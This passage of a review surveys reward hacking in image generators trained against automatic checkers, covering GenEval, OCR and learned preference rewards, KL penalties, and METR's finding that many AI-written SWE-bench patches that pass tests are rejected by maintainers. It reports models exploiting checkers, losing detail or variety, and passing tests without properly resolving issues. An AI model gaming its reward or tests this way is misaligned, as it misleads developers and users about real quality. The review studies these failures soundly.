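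Other researchers have had less success with the penalty. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained the related Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward. Without a penalty, PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82. With one, it reached only 21.84, and the sample pictures looked worse. They call the penalty fragile because a strong one blocks learning and a weak one doesn't prevent reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, the penalty lowered the score by only 0.1 points, so the disagreement may be due to tuning and training time.

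The best strength also depends on the task. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a training method with a similar setting that controls how close the model must stay to its original version. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, but training collapsed at 4. On a text-rendering task, 12 worked better than 6. They suggest that GenEval needs a looser constraint because fixing the number or position of objects changes more of the picture than correcting a few letters.

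### Why equal scores can hide different pictures

A GenEval prompt such as "a photo of two trains" leaves almost everything about the picture unspecified. The trains can stand in a detailed station at dusk or on a blank background. Both pictures get the full reward, so the checker's reward doesn't train the model to produce one rather than the other.

The standard formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues use in deriving their method, shows what the penalty adds. For a prompt $c$ and a picture $x$ with reward $r(x,c)$, the ideal trained model satisfies

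$$
\pi^*(x\mid c)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}.
$$

If two pictures $x$ and $y$ earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel:

$$
\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi^*(y\mid c)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)} .
$$

Suppose that, among its correct pictures of two trains, the original model made nine detailed photographs for every flat drawing. The ideal penalized model keeps that ratio and makes correct pictures more often. Without a penalty, a model that makes only flat drawings scores as well on the training objective as one that makes only photographs. The style the model ends up with depends on what is easiest to learn and easiest for the detector to recognize.

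The formula also shows why the penalty need not lower the final score. When $\beta$ is 0.04, the formula multiplies the odds of a fully correct picture over one that earns no reward by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Real training only approximates this result, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

Wang and colleagues saw this loss of detail when they applied Flow-GRPO to another generator, FLUX.1-dev. At a GenEval score of 0.85, the pictures had lost much of their detail, and at 0.89 they were almost flat drawings. The researchers scored the pictures with UnifiedReward on three scales from 1 to 5.

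| Model | GenEval | Fit to prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.62 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| Trained with Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| Trained with Flow-GRPO, later | 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |
| Trained with GDRO | 0.85 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.16 |

The score for matching the prompt kept rising as the pictures got worse. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts mention only objects and their attributes, so a picture can lose nearly all its detail and still match the prompt. The people who audited GenEval would have missed this loss too, because they also judged whether pictures matched their prompts.

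Coherence and style scores fell surprisingly little, given that the pictures had become almost flat drawings. Either this kind of damage barely affects the automatic scorer's results, or the published examples are worse than average.

Wang and colleagues also combined GenEval with the quality scores into a "corrected score", on which the later Flow-GRPO model does no better than the original FLUX.1-dev. That result depends heavily on the formula, which subtracts 3 from the average of coherence and style before multiplying by the GenEval score. Subtracting 2 instead would put the trained model clearly ahead. The corrected score doesn't show how much loss of detail people would accept for more accurate pictures.

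### Transfer to other automatic tests

Liu and colleagues checked whether the model had learned more than GenEval's own objects and numbers. They trained a version on 60 of the 80 kinds of object and tested it on the other 20. It scored 0.90 on these unseen objects, compared with 0.64 for the original model. Position scores rose from 0.26 to 0.84, so much of what the model learned about arranging objects carried over to new ones.

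Counting carried over less well. After training on prompts for two, three or four objects, the model drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% but still far below its 95% on the numbers in its training prompts.

In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to FUDOKI, a model that builds pictures from discrete codes. They repeated the test with unseen objects, and training raised the score from 0.56 to 0.77. The score for single objects barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.76, while the score for position rose from 0.32 to 0.71. The training seems to have taught the model much more about combining and placing objects than about drawing unfamiliar ones.

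Both teams also used T2I-CompBench++, an automatic test with a wider range of objects and relationships.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before → after | FUDOKI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture plane | 0.285 → 0.545 | 0.103 → 0.279 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 → 0.447 | 0.216 → 0.307 |
| Counting | 0.593 → 0.675 | 0.378 → 0.437 |
| Color | 0.799 → 0.838 | 0.464 → 0.553 |
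| Shape | 0.567 → 0.613 | 0.349 → 0.394 |
| Texture | 0.734 → 0.724 | 0.430 → 0.507 |
| Other relations | 0.315 → 0.320 | 0.285 → 0.292 |

For both models, the largest gain was in position in the picture plane, which training on GenEval targets directly, and scores for relations other than position hardly changed. The texture score fell slightly for Stable Diffusion but rose for FUDOKI, so training on GenEval doesn't always lower it. Wan and colleagues point out that several categories use prompts much like GenEval's, which probably explains part of the improvement.

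DPG-Bench is a harder test of transfer because its prompts are longer. Training on GenEval's checker raised FUDOKI's GenEval score by 32 points but left its DPG-Bench score almost unchanged, at 77.86 compared with 77.95 before training. Wan and colleagues suggest that DPG-Bench's prompts are too long and complex for practice on short templates to help.

GenEval 2 would be demanding for similar reasons, because it has unfamiliar objects and longer prompts. Wan and colleagues report scores only for the original GenEval, even though their paper appeared after GenEval 2.

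### How much of the gain people would see

A GenEval score of 0.95 is unusually high. No model in the human audit scored above 0.872 on the checker, partly because of false fails. If 95% of the trained model's pictures pass, at most 5% can be false fails, compared with at least 17.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

Training on the checker has therefore probably taught the model both to follow prompts better and to draw objects in ways that the detector recognizes more easily. People may also like a clear view of each object, but if a picture already matches its prompt, making its objects easier to detect raises the score without improving the match.

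The audit gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. FLUX.1-dev had a checker score of 62.9, almost the same as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's before training, and people accepted 73.1% of its pictures. If people would have accepted a similar share of the untrained Stable Diffusion model's pictures, human acceptance could have risen by at most 27 points, while the checker score rose by 32. The gain in human acceptance could be much smaller if training also increased the number of false passes.

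*EPIC* (2026), which describes a way to control a generator without retraining it, also checks GenEval for false fails. The researchers had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had rejected, and it judged that 190 met the requirements. For this reason, they rely mainly on GenEval 2 and treat the original GenEval as a secondary test. However, checking rejected pictures can't reveal false passes, which are the errors a model trained on the checker is most likely to exploit.

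### Later methods and their evidence on reward hacking

Liu and colleagues conclude that very little reward hacking occurred in their penalized run, with occasional cases on certain prompts. They base this on the automatic scores and on looking at sample pictures. Each score is calculated from one picture, so the scores can't reveal a loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward without a penalty, the quality scores stayed high, but the model produced nearly the same picture every time, in a single style.

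Later work has mostly used similar evidence. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) also trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and checks for reward hacking with four of the same automatic scores. In another example of accuracy and quality diverging, the model still followed instructions accurately but produced noticeably worse-looking pictures when the researchers removed a restriction on which generation steps it trains on.

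*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how training assigns credit. Flow-GRPO gives every step the reward of the finished picture. The paper's method, TP-GRPO, completes the picture from the points just before and just after a step, and credits the step with the difference in reward. A step that turns a falling reward into a rising one, or the reverse, gets credit for everything that follows.

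They tested two versions of TP-GRPO against their own rerun of Flow-GRPO and a simplified version of another method, TempFlow-GRPO.

| Model | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.603 | 3.83 | 5.38 | 0.60 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 3.86 | 5.22 | 0.88 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, simplified | 0.970 | 3.40 | 5.08 | 0.86 |
| TP-GRPO, first version | 0.971 | 3.96 | 5.35 | 0.93 |
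| TP-GRPO, second version | 0.973 | 3.98 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

The four trained models score within 0.6 points of one another on GenEval, a difference too small to matter in practice, but their DeQA scores differ by more than half a point. At this level, GenEval scores are almost useless for telling which model makes better pictures.

Tong and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking in TP-GRPO's pictures, but they were judging their own method. They also noticed that some Flow-GRPO pictures had lost fine detail and become hard to make out, even though that model's average DeQA score was slightly higher than the original model's. They had a reason to look for faults in Flow-GRPO, the older method, but some pictures can be visibly damaged even when the average quality score is good.

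Wan and colleagues report that FUDOKI rose from 0.61 to 0.93 on GenEval without a KL penalty and without evident reward hacking. On DrawBench, five automatic scores improved and only the Aesthetic Score fell, by a small amount. In the Stable Diffusion run without a penalty, by contrast, every quality score dropped. Adding a KL penalty to FUDOKI's training left its GenEval score at 0.93 and improved most of the other scores.

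FUDOKI's starting point may explain part of the difference. Wan and colleagues ran it without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. With guidance, the original FUDOKI scores 0.77 on GenEval. Half of the 32-point gain therefore only makes up for the missing guidance, as may some of the improvement in picture quality.

Liu, Tong, Wan and their colleagues did not ask people to compare the GenEval-trained models with the originals. Two of the other teams did have people compare trained image models. Wang and colleagues recruited 21 people, and Mao and colleagues collected 12,000 judgments from 12 expert raters. But these models had learned from other rewards, including one for rendering text legibly.

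## Image models trained to render text, judged by people

Mao and colleagues had people compare pictures from an image generator before and after it was trained with an automatic checker that scores the text in its pictures. The GenEval experiments did not include a comparison like this. Image generators often misspell signs and labels, so developers train them on prompts that ask for particular words, such as "Student Driver Stay Back", and reward them when software can read those words in the picture.

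### How the reward scores a sign

The checker uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the letters in an image into text. The reward for a picture is

$$
r = 1-\frac{d}{n},
$$

where $n$ is the number of characters the prompt asks for. The edit distance $d$ is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the text the software read into the requested text.

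Suppose the prompt asks for a sign with the word RESTAURANT, which has 10 letters. RESTARANT needs one insertion, so it scores 0.9. RESTUARANT needs two replacements and scores 0.8, and a blank sign scores 0. Like the graded counting reward, this reward gives partial credit for near misses.

The reward doesn't measure the rest of the picture, which still affects how easily the software can read the sign. Suppose all 16 pictures in a group spell the word correctly. In eight, the sign hangs over a distant shopfront and the software misreads one letter, giving a reward of 0.9, while in the other eight the word fills the frame and the software reads it perfectly, giving a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the pictures with distant signs get an advantage of −1 and those with huge signs get +1. Training then pushes the model toward huge lettering, even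 though the distant signs were also spelled correctly.

OCR also produces false passes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TextPecker* that it tends to output the intended word even when letters are damaged, and to skip badly blurred text. An R with a missing stroke can therefore get a full score. They trained a recognizer to flag malformed characters and based half of the reward on letter shape, with a fivefold penalty, so one bad letter in ten lowers the letter-shape score from 1 to 0.5. *TextAlign* (2026) addresses the same weakness with a vision-language model that checks whether the picture has any readable text, whether the words are right, and whether the letters are well formed.

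### What the raters saw

Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO, using OCR as the reward and no KL penalty. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert raters then viewed pictures two at a time and chose the better one on aesthetics, match to the prompt, and quality, which covered distortions and other visible faults. The researchers made ten of these comparisons between models, covering several rewards and training methods, with 100 prompts for each reward setting and 12,000 judgments in all.

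The text-trained model gained 33 points on the checkable component, but raters put it below the original on two of the three human measures, aesthetics and quality.

This is direct evidence against full transfer, but the raters didn't choose an overall winner. Correct spelling might make up for a plainer picture for someone ordering a shop sign, but not for someone making a street scene.

The study's size is not entirely clear. The supplement by Mao and colleagues describes 100 questions with three raters each, or 300 judgments. The published win rates fit 1,200 judgments per comparison better, because a share of 300 judgments, rounded to one decimal place, can end only in .0, .3 or .7, and the paper reports rates such as 72.4% and 77.6%. Even with 1,200 judgments, the effective sample is smaller because the same 12 people judged the same 100 prompts.

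Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) saw similar damage in *GRPO-Guard*, where they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three different rewards without a KL penalty. As training to render text continued, lettering filled more and more of each picture, until the surrounding scene and the variety between pictures collapsed.

| Reward used in training | Steps | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | Combined quality score |
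|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.63 | 0.58 | 21.5 | 1.00 |
| Text accuracy | 480 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 20.8 | 0.88 |
| GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 20.4 | 0.84 |
| PickScore | 1,020 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 23.1 | 1.16 |

The combined score averages the scores from three models that predict human preference (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), each relative to the original generator's score. Training on text rendering lowered it by 12%, which is consistent with what Mao and colleagues' raters saw. This training also lowered the model's GenEval score by 11 points, so the model got worse at drawing the objects people asked for. Training on GenEval barely improved text rendering.

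The damage can be smaller. When Wang, Liang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev to render text with a similar method, DanceGRPO, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.90, while GenEval stayed at 0.63 and the combined quality score fell by only 4%.

### Preference scores as rewards

When Mao and colleagues used PickScore as the reward, the PickScore went up, but raters found the resulting pictures lower in quality than the original model's. PickScore had looked like a more promising reward than OCR because it was trained on people's choices between pictures and is meant to predict a judgment of the whole picture.

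Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the model trained on PickScore drew nearly the same face from every random starting point and gave people distorted bodies, even though every measure in the table improved, including the combined quality score. The three scores in that combined measure may miss the same flaws PickScore does, and because each rates one picture at a time, they can't detect the repeated face.

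HPSv2, another learned preference score, failed more abruptly. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to train FLUX.1-dev. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. Training with UnifiedReward instead gradually made the pictures unnaturally dark.

Other automatic scores gave conflicting signals about the HPSv2-trained model:

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Trained on HPSv2 |
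|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| UniGenBench (following detailed prompts) | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.13 | 6.20 |

Scores on the two tests of prompt-following fell, while all three quality scores rose. These scores may have been measured before the worst of the collapse, but this model's sample pictures are oversaturated too. A developer who checked for reward hacking with PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score would have found nothing wrong.

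Learned preference scores are therefore proxies, just as OCR is. They are meant to measure something broader, but the models that produce them were trained on a particular collection of pictures. Training can lead a generator to produce pictures unlike any in that collection, and a high score for those no longer means that people would like them. According to Mao and colleagues, such scorers favor oversaturated colors and give low scores to many good pictures.

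Wang, Li and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how GRPO calculates advantages. HPSv2 gives similar pictures almost the same score. If half the pictures in a group score 0.290 and half score 0.291, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. They call this an *illusory advantage* because the model learns strongly from differences that may be only noise or bias in the scorer.

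Pref-GRPO has a model compare every pair of pictures in a group and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward. The researchers also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates, to separate the effect of using win rates from that of the new comparison model. This change alone greatly reduced the drift toward dark pictures.

That test supports the use of win rates, but it doesn't fit the explanation well, because a win rate also turns a difference of 0.001 into a full win. Win rates do limit the influence of a single outlier. In a group of eight, one picture that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65, while the top picture in a ranking without ties gets only 1.53. This may be part of why training was more stable. Most of Pref-GRPO's improvement in prompt-following came from the comparison model. Win rates from the old scores raised the UniGenBench result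 from 63.6 to 64.3, and the comparison model raised it to 69.5.

### Adding reference pictures to the reward

Mao and colleagues' own remedy, Adv-GRPO, corrects the reward using good reference pictures. They made eight for each prompt with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. When the model's average PickScore rises above the references' average, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain part of PickScore to rate the references higher than the model's pictures. Training then continues with the corrected scorer.

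An OCR rule has nothing to retrain, so for text they added a second term to the reward:

$$
r=\lambda\, r_{\text{OCR}}+(1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{similarity}} .
$$

The similarity term uses CLIP to measure how closely a picture resembles a reference picture, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between this term and the OCR reward. A white page covered in huge letters can still get a perfect OCR reward, but its low similarity to the reference reduces its total reward.

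Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, the same as with OCR alone, and raters preferred the new model's aesthetics to the Flow-GRPO model's in 85.3% of comparisons. The new model beat the original Stable Diffusion 3 on match to the prompt in 77.6% of comparisons but was still slightly worse on aesthetics. The extra term prevented most of the damage, and people could see the benefit of better text.

As in the GenEval experiments, equal scores on the checkable component hid a clear difference between two models, and this time people saw it.

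Mao and colleagues were testing their own method, and several of their choices may have helped it. Their Flow-GRPO baseline for the human comparison had no KL penalty, although Liu and colleagues recommend one. The reference pictures came from Qwen-Image, a stronger model, so some of the gain may come from imitating that model rather than from fixing the reward. They also trained the raters on example pictures, resolved inconsistent ratings and refined the guidelines during the study. These steps make ratings more consistent, but they can also bring the raters closer to the researchers' own taste.

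Imitation alone, tested by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 directly on reference pictures, brought text accuracy to only 0.68, so it can't explain the gain in text. It could still explain much of the gain in appearance.

In another experiment, they dropped the text reward and trained the model to make pictures that DINO, a general-purpose vision model, could not distinguish from the reference images. Raters preferred the new model's pictures to the original model's on all three criteria, and on aesthetics they did so in 72.4% of comparisons. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69. Here a reward for the whole picture also improved the checkable skills, though much less than a reward aimed at text did.

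Training on two rewards together does not always improve both. When Mao and colleagues trained on OCR and PickScore together, text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below where it had started. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), a report on a recent image model, describes a final training stage that uses an OCR reward for prompts that ask for text and a learned preference score for the others. The developers kept the OCR reward because a picture can get a high score from a preference model and still have missing or repeated words.

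### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty is a simpler remedy, but the published results on it conflict. Liu and colleagues trained with the penalty and reported a text accuracy of 0.92, with picture quality largely preserved. When Mao and colleagues added a penalty to their Flow-GRPO run, accuracy reached only 0.80 and sample pictures still looked worse.

Training time could explain much of the difference. Mao and colleagues' runs levelled off after about 1,000 steps, but a run with a penalty may take longer. A penalty with a weight of 0.04 made text training much less efficient, according to the supplement to the conference version of *GRPO-Guard* (2026), which shares five authors with *Flow-GRPO*. On GenEval, Liu and colleagues' penalized model took longer but eventually caught up. The 0.80 may therefore come from a run that was still improving.

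The strength of the penalty matters too, and more for text than for GenEval, because a small spelling mistake lowers the reward only slightly. A correct RESTAURANT sign gets a reward only 0.1 higher than a sign with one wrong letter. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the formula for the ideal penalized model therefore raises the correct sign's odds over the misspelled one by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.04}$, or about 12. For one wrong letter in a 25-character slogan, the factor is 2.7. Both are much smaller than the factor for GenEval. A penalty that is harmless on GenEval could thus leave many small spelling mistakes in place, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards weakens this effect.

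The same weight can also produce different penalties, because the formula for image models divides by the square of the noise added at each step. Halving the noise therefore quadruples the penalty.

The two teams may have penalized different things. Liu and colleagues penalize the model for differing from its original version. In Mao and colleagues' paper, the formula instead penalizes differences from the slightly older version that produced the latest pictures. Such a penalty would slow each update but wouldn't stop the model from drifting far from the original over many updates. This could explain why Mao and colleagues found that the penalty lowered accuracy and did little to protect quality. But the formula may contain a notation error that isn't in their code.

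The two teams also used different base models, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both models started with almost the same text accuracy, so a weaker starting point can't explain the gap, but one may tolerate changes better than the other. Separating these explanations would require training a single base model with several penalty strengths until each run levels off.

Wang, Liang and colleagues think the need for a strong penalty comes partly from a fault in the training algorithm. GRPO clips the probability ratio between the new and old versions of the model, but in image models this ratio tends to fall slightly below 1, so it almost never reaches the upper limit for rewarded pictures. In the Flow-GRPO run they examined, that limit never took effect.

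They recentered the ratios and evened out the size of updates across the image generation steps. Without any KL penalty, the corrected method reached a text accuracy of 0.93, with GenEval at 0.65 and the combined quality score at 0.99. Human evaluators who compared 100 pairs of images also clearly preferred its image quality and overall quality to those of ordinary Flow-GRPO. They compared only the two trained models, so their votes don't show whether either was better than the original model.

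## Test-passing patches reviewed by project maintainers

Software maintainers judge a patch as a whole when they decide whether to merge it, whereas the raters in the image studies scored separate qualities, such as aesthetics or the match to the prompt. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. They accepted far fewer patches than had passed the tests. Their acceptance rate probably also rose more slowly than the test pass rate from older models to newer ones, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

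### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a collection of real issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the project's code from just before developers resolved it. An AI agent reads the issue, explores the code and submits a patch, without seeing the tests used to score it.

The tests come from the developers' original fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The rest pass on the old code and should keep passing, so they catch patches that break something else. A patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

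Some of the original benchmark's tests rejected valid fixes, and some issues were too vague for anyone to know what the tests would require. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). AI companies soon began to report scores on this set whenever they released a leading model.

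### What the maintainers decided

METR used existing attempts by five models at 95 of the 500 issues. The issues came from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). Two scikit-learn maintainers and one from each of the other projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and METR used the 31 that had failed only for a side check. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the patches.

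The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged to resolve the issues, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about.

METR corrected for this strictness by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

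On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their corrected acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after correction. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI-written ones and nearly 70% of the human-written ones.

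The correction is fairly rough. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. Dividing by the baseline corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for poor patches that they accept. Correcting for those too would widen the gap. But maintainers may have recognized some patches that were already part of their project. If that made them more lenient toward human work, the baseline is too high and the gap too wide. None of these problems seems large enough to remove the gap.

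METR also applied a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' corrected scores were still about half their test scores, so minor unfinished work doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

METR sorted the rejected patches into those that didn't properly resolve the issue, those that broke other code, those of poor quality, and a small remainder. Poor quality included verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models in ways the test scores didn't reflect.

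Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted many more of its patches. But they also found more patches that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the acceptance rate hardly changed. On many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a working patch that maintainers rejected only for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, with only three more patches passing the tests.

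The rate of transfer therefore depends heavily on which two models are compared. It was close to zero from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, but from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 the quality of the work improved more than the tests could measure.

GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse. The difference is especially large when METR converts the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to complete a task that the model is expected to complete half the time.

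| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizon estimates are rough. SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and most of its tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate well beyond the data. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but it is not confident about how fast either horizon is growing.

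### What the study can't show about the models

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after reading the maintainer's comments. The 47 human patches had presumably been revised this way before the projects merged them. METR therefore warns against treating the results as a fair comparison of AI and people. It also doesn't claim that the models face a fundamental limit, since better prompting might fix many of the problems with style and project conventions.

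The review also differed from ordinary practice. Projects usually run automated checks on every proposed change, but METR couldn't run them on old copies of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on being told that the patches had passed tests. Nobody had instructed the agents to write tests, so METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favored the AI patches.

These conditions make the acceptance rates a poor guide to how useful an agent would be to a team that works with it over several rounds. They affect the comparison between maintainers' decisions and test results much less, because the maintainers reviewed the same patches that were tested.

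### Did acceptance rise as fast as the test scores?

METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the models' release dates. Corrected acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 20 points, and METR treats the result as only suggestive. The published figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance by about 18, or roughly 0.66 points of acceptance for each point of test score. Without the correction, the ratio is roughly 0.45.

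The estimate changes a great deal with the choice of models and projects.

| Comparison | Level gap (standard error) | Gain gap per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| The same, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Record-setting models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
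| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Limiting the analysis to models that were state of the art when they came out removes only GPT-5, but it cuts the gain gap by more than half and leaves an interval from about −20 to 28 points. On scikit-learn the gap reverses, with acceptance appearing to have risen faster than the test score, although chance could explain that too. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a difference between those projects may only be a difference between the two reviewers.

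The standard errors also leave out some of the uncertainty. METR calculated them for these five models and treated the 68% baseline as exact. A different set of models from the same period could have given a different trend.

Even if the gap is growing, the tests may be no worse a guide to a patch's quality than before. Suppose maintainers always accept the same share $c$ of the patches that pass. If the test score is $s$, the level gap is

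$$
s-cs=(1-c)\,s ,
$$

which grows whenever $s$ does. After correction, $c$ is about 0.58 in METR's data. With test scores rising by 28 points a year, the gap would widen by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured. So the results fit a simple account in which models pass the tests more often and the chance that a passing patch satisfies a maintainer stays about the same. On that account, gains on the tests do carry over, at a discount.

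### The argument that merge rates haven't improved

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bleaker conclusion from METR's results. It looks only at the acceptance rates and finds no sign of improvement since early 2025. The post compares three descriptions of the data: a steady upward slope, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a constant rate. It tests each by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the description to the others, and predicting the omitted model's rate.

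| Description | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| One step | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Constant rate | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

The constant rate predicts best, and the post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

Five data points can't support that conclusion. The typical errors differ by less than 1.5 points, while the sampling error on each model's corrected rate is about 12 points either way. Testing by leaving out one model at a time also puts a sloped line at a disadvantage. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, the line has to be extended back about eight months from the next-oldest model to predict its rate. With so few noisy points, a flat line is often the safest prediction even when the true trend is upward. The winning description also implies no improvement since mid-2024, which contradicts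 the step the post describes in the data.

Some commenters on *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected to the choice of models. The series mixes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with the larger Opus 4 and a single OpenAI model, so some of the ups and downs may reflect differences in size and company rather than change over time. It also ends with Sonnet 4.5, before the releases that many programmers regarded as a clear advance. Another commenter largely agreed with the post, arguing that the basic models improve only in occasional jumps and that most of the steady progress comes from the software that runs them. Another doubted that human contributors to open-source projects do much better than 50% on a first submission.

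The post accepts that newer models may be better, but points out that people also reported large advances during 2025. This is a fair warning against relying on impressions. METR's data are too sparse to either show or rule out a steady rise in acceptance between early and late 2025.

### What was missing on harder tasks

The human fixes in METR's March 2026 sample were small, changing about 17 lines on average. An earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. Its 18 issues came from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis, and had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. One task was to write a function that slices text without splitting an emoji made up of several codes.

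METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the issues. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the patches in detail and judged that none could be merged as is.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
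| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 2 of 4 |

As expected, patches that passed the tests tended to implement the main function correctly. The other problems were nearly as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed. Only four patches passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that test results are a poor guide to the quality of documentation or formatting. If so, a model could get much better at passing tests without improving at either.

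All four passing patches also lacked adequate tests of their own. Maintainers in the later study were told to overlook inadequate tests, so the gap it found would probably have been wider under the projects' normal rules.

A patch that isn't ready to merge can still be valuable. METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. These estimates came from staff who compared each patch with the human solution, and METR calls them very rough. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and testing than much everyday software.

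METR ran the pilot partly to explain why early-2025 AI tools had slowed experienced developers in a separate trial, though METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed them up. In discussing the pilot, METR also raised the possibility that training with automatic rewards makes models improve faster on work that software can check. Neither the pilot nor the later study can test this idea, because both used released models.

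### Tests that reject valid patches

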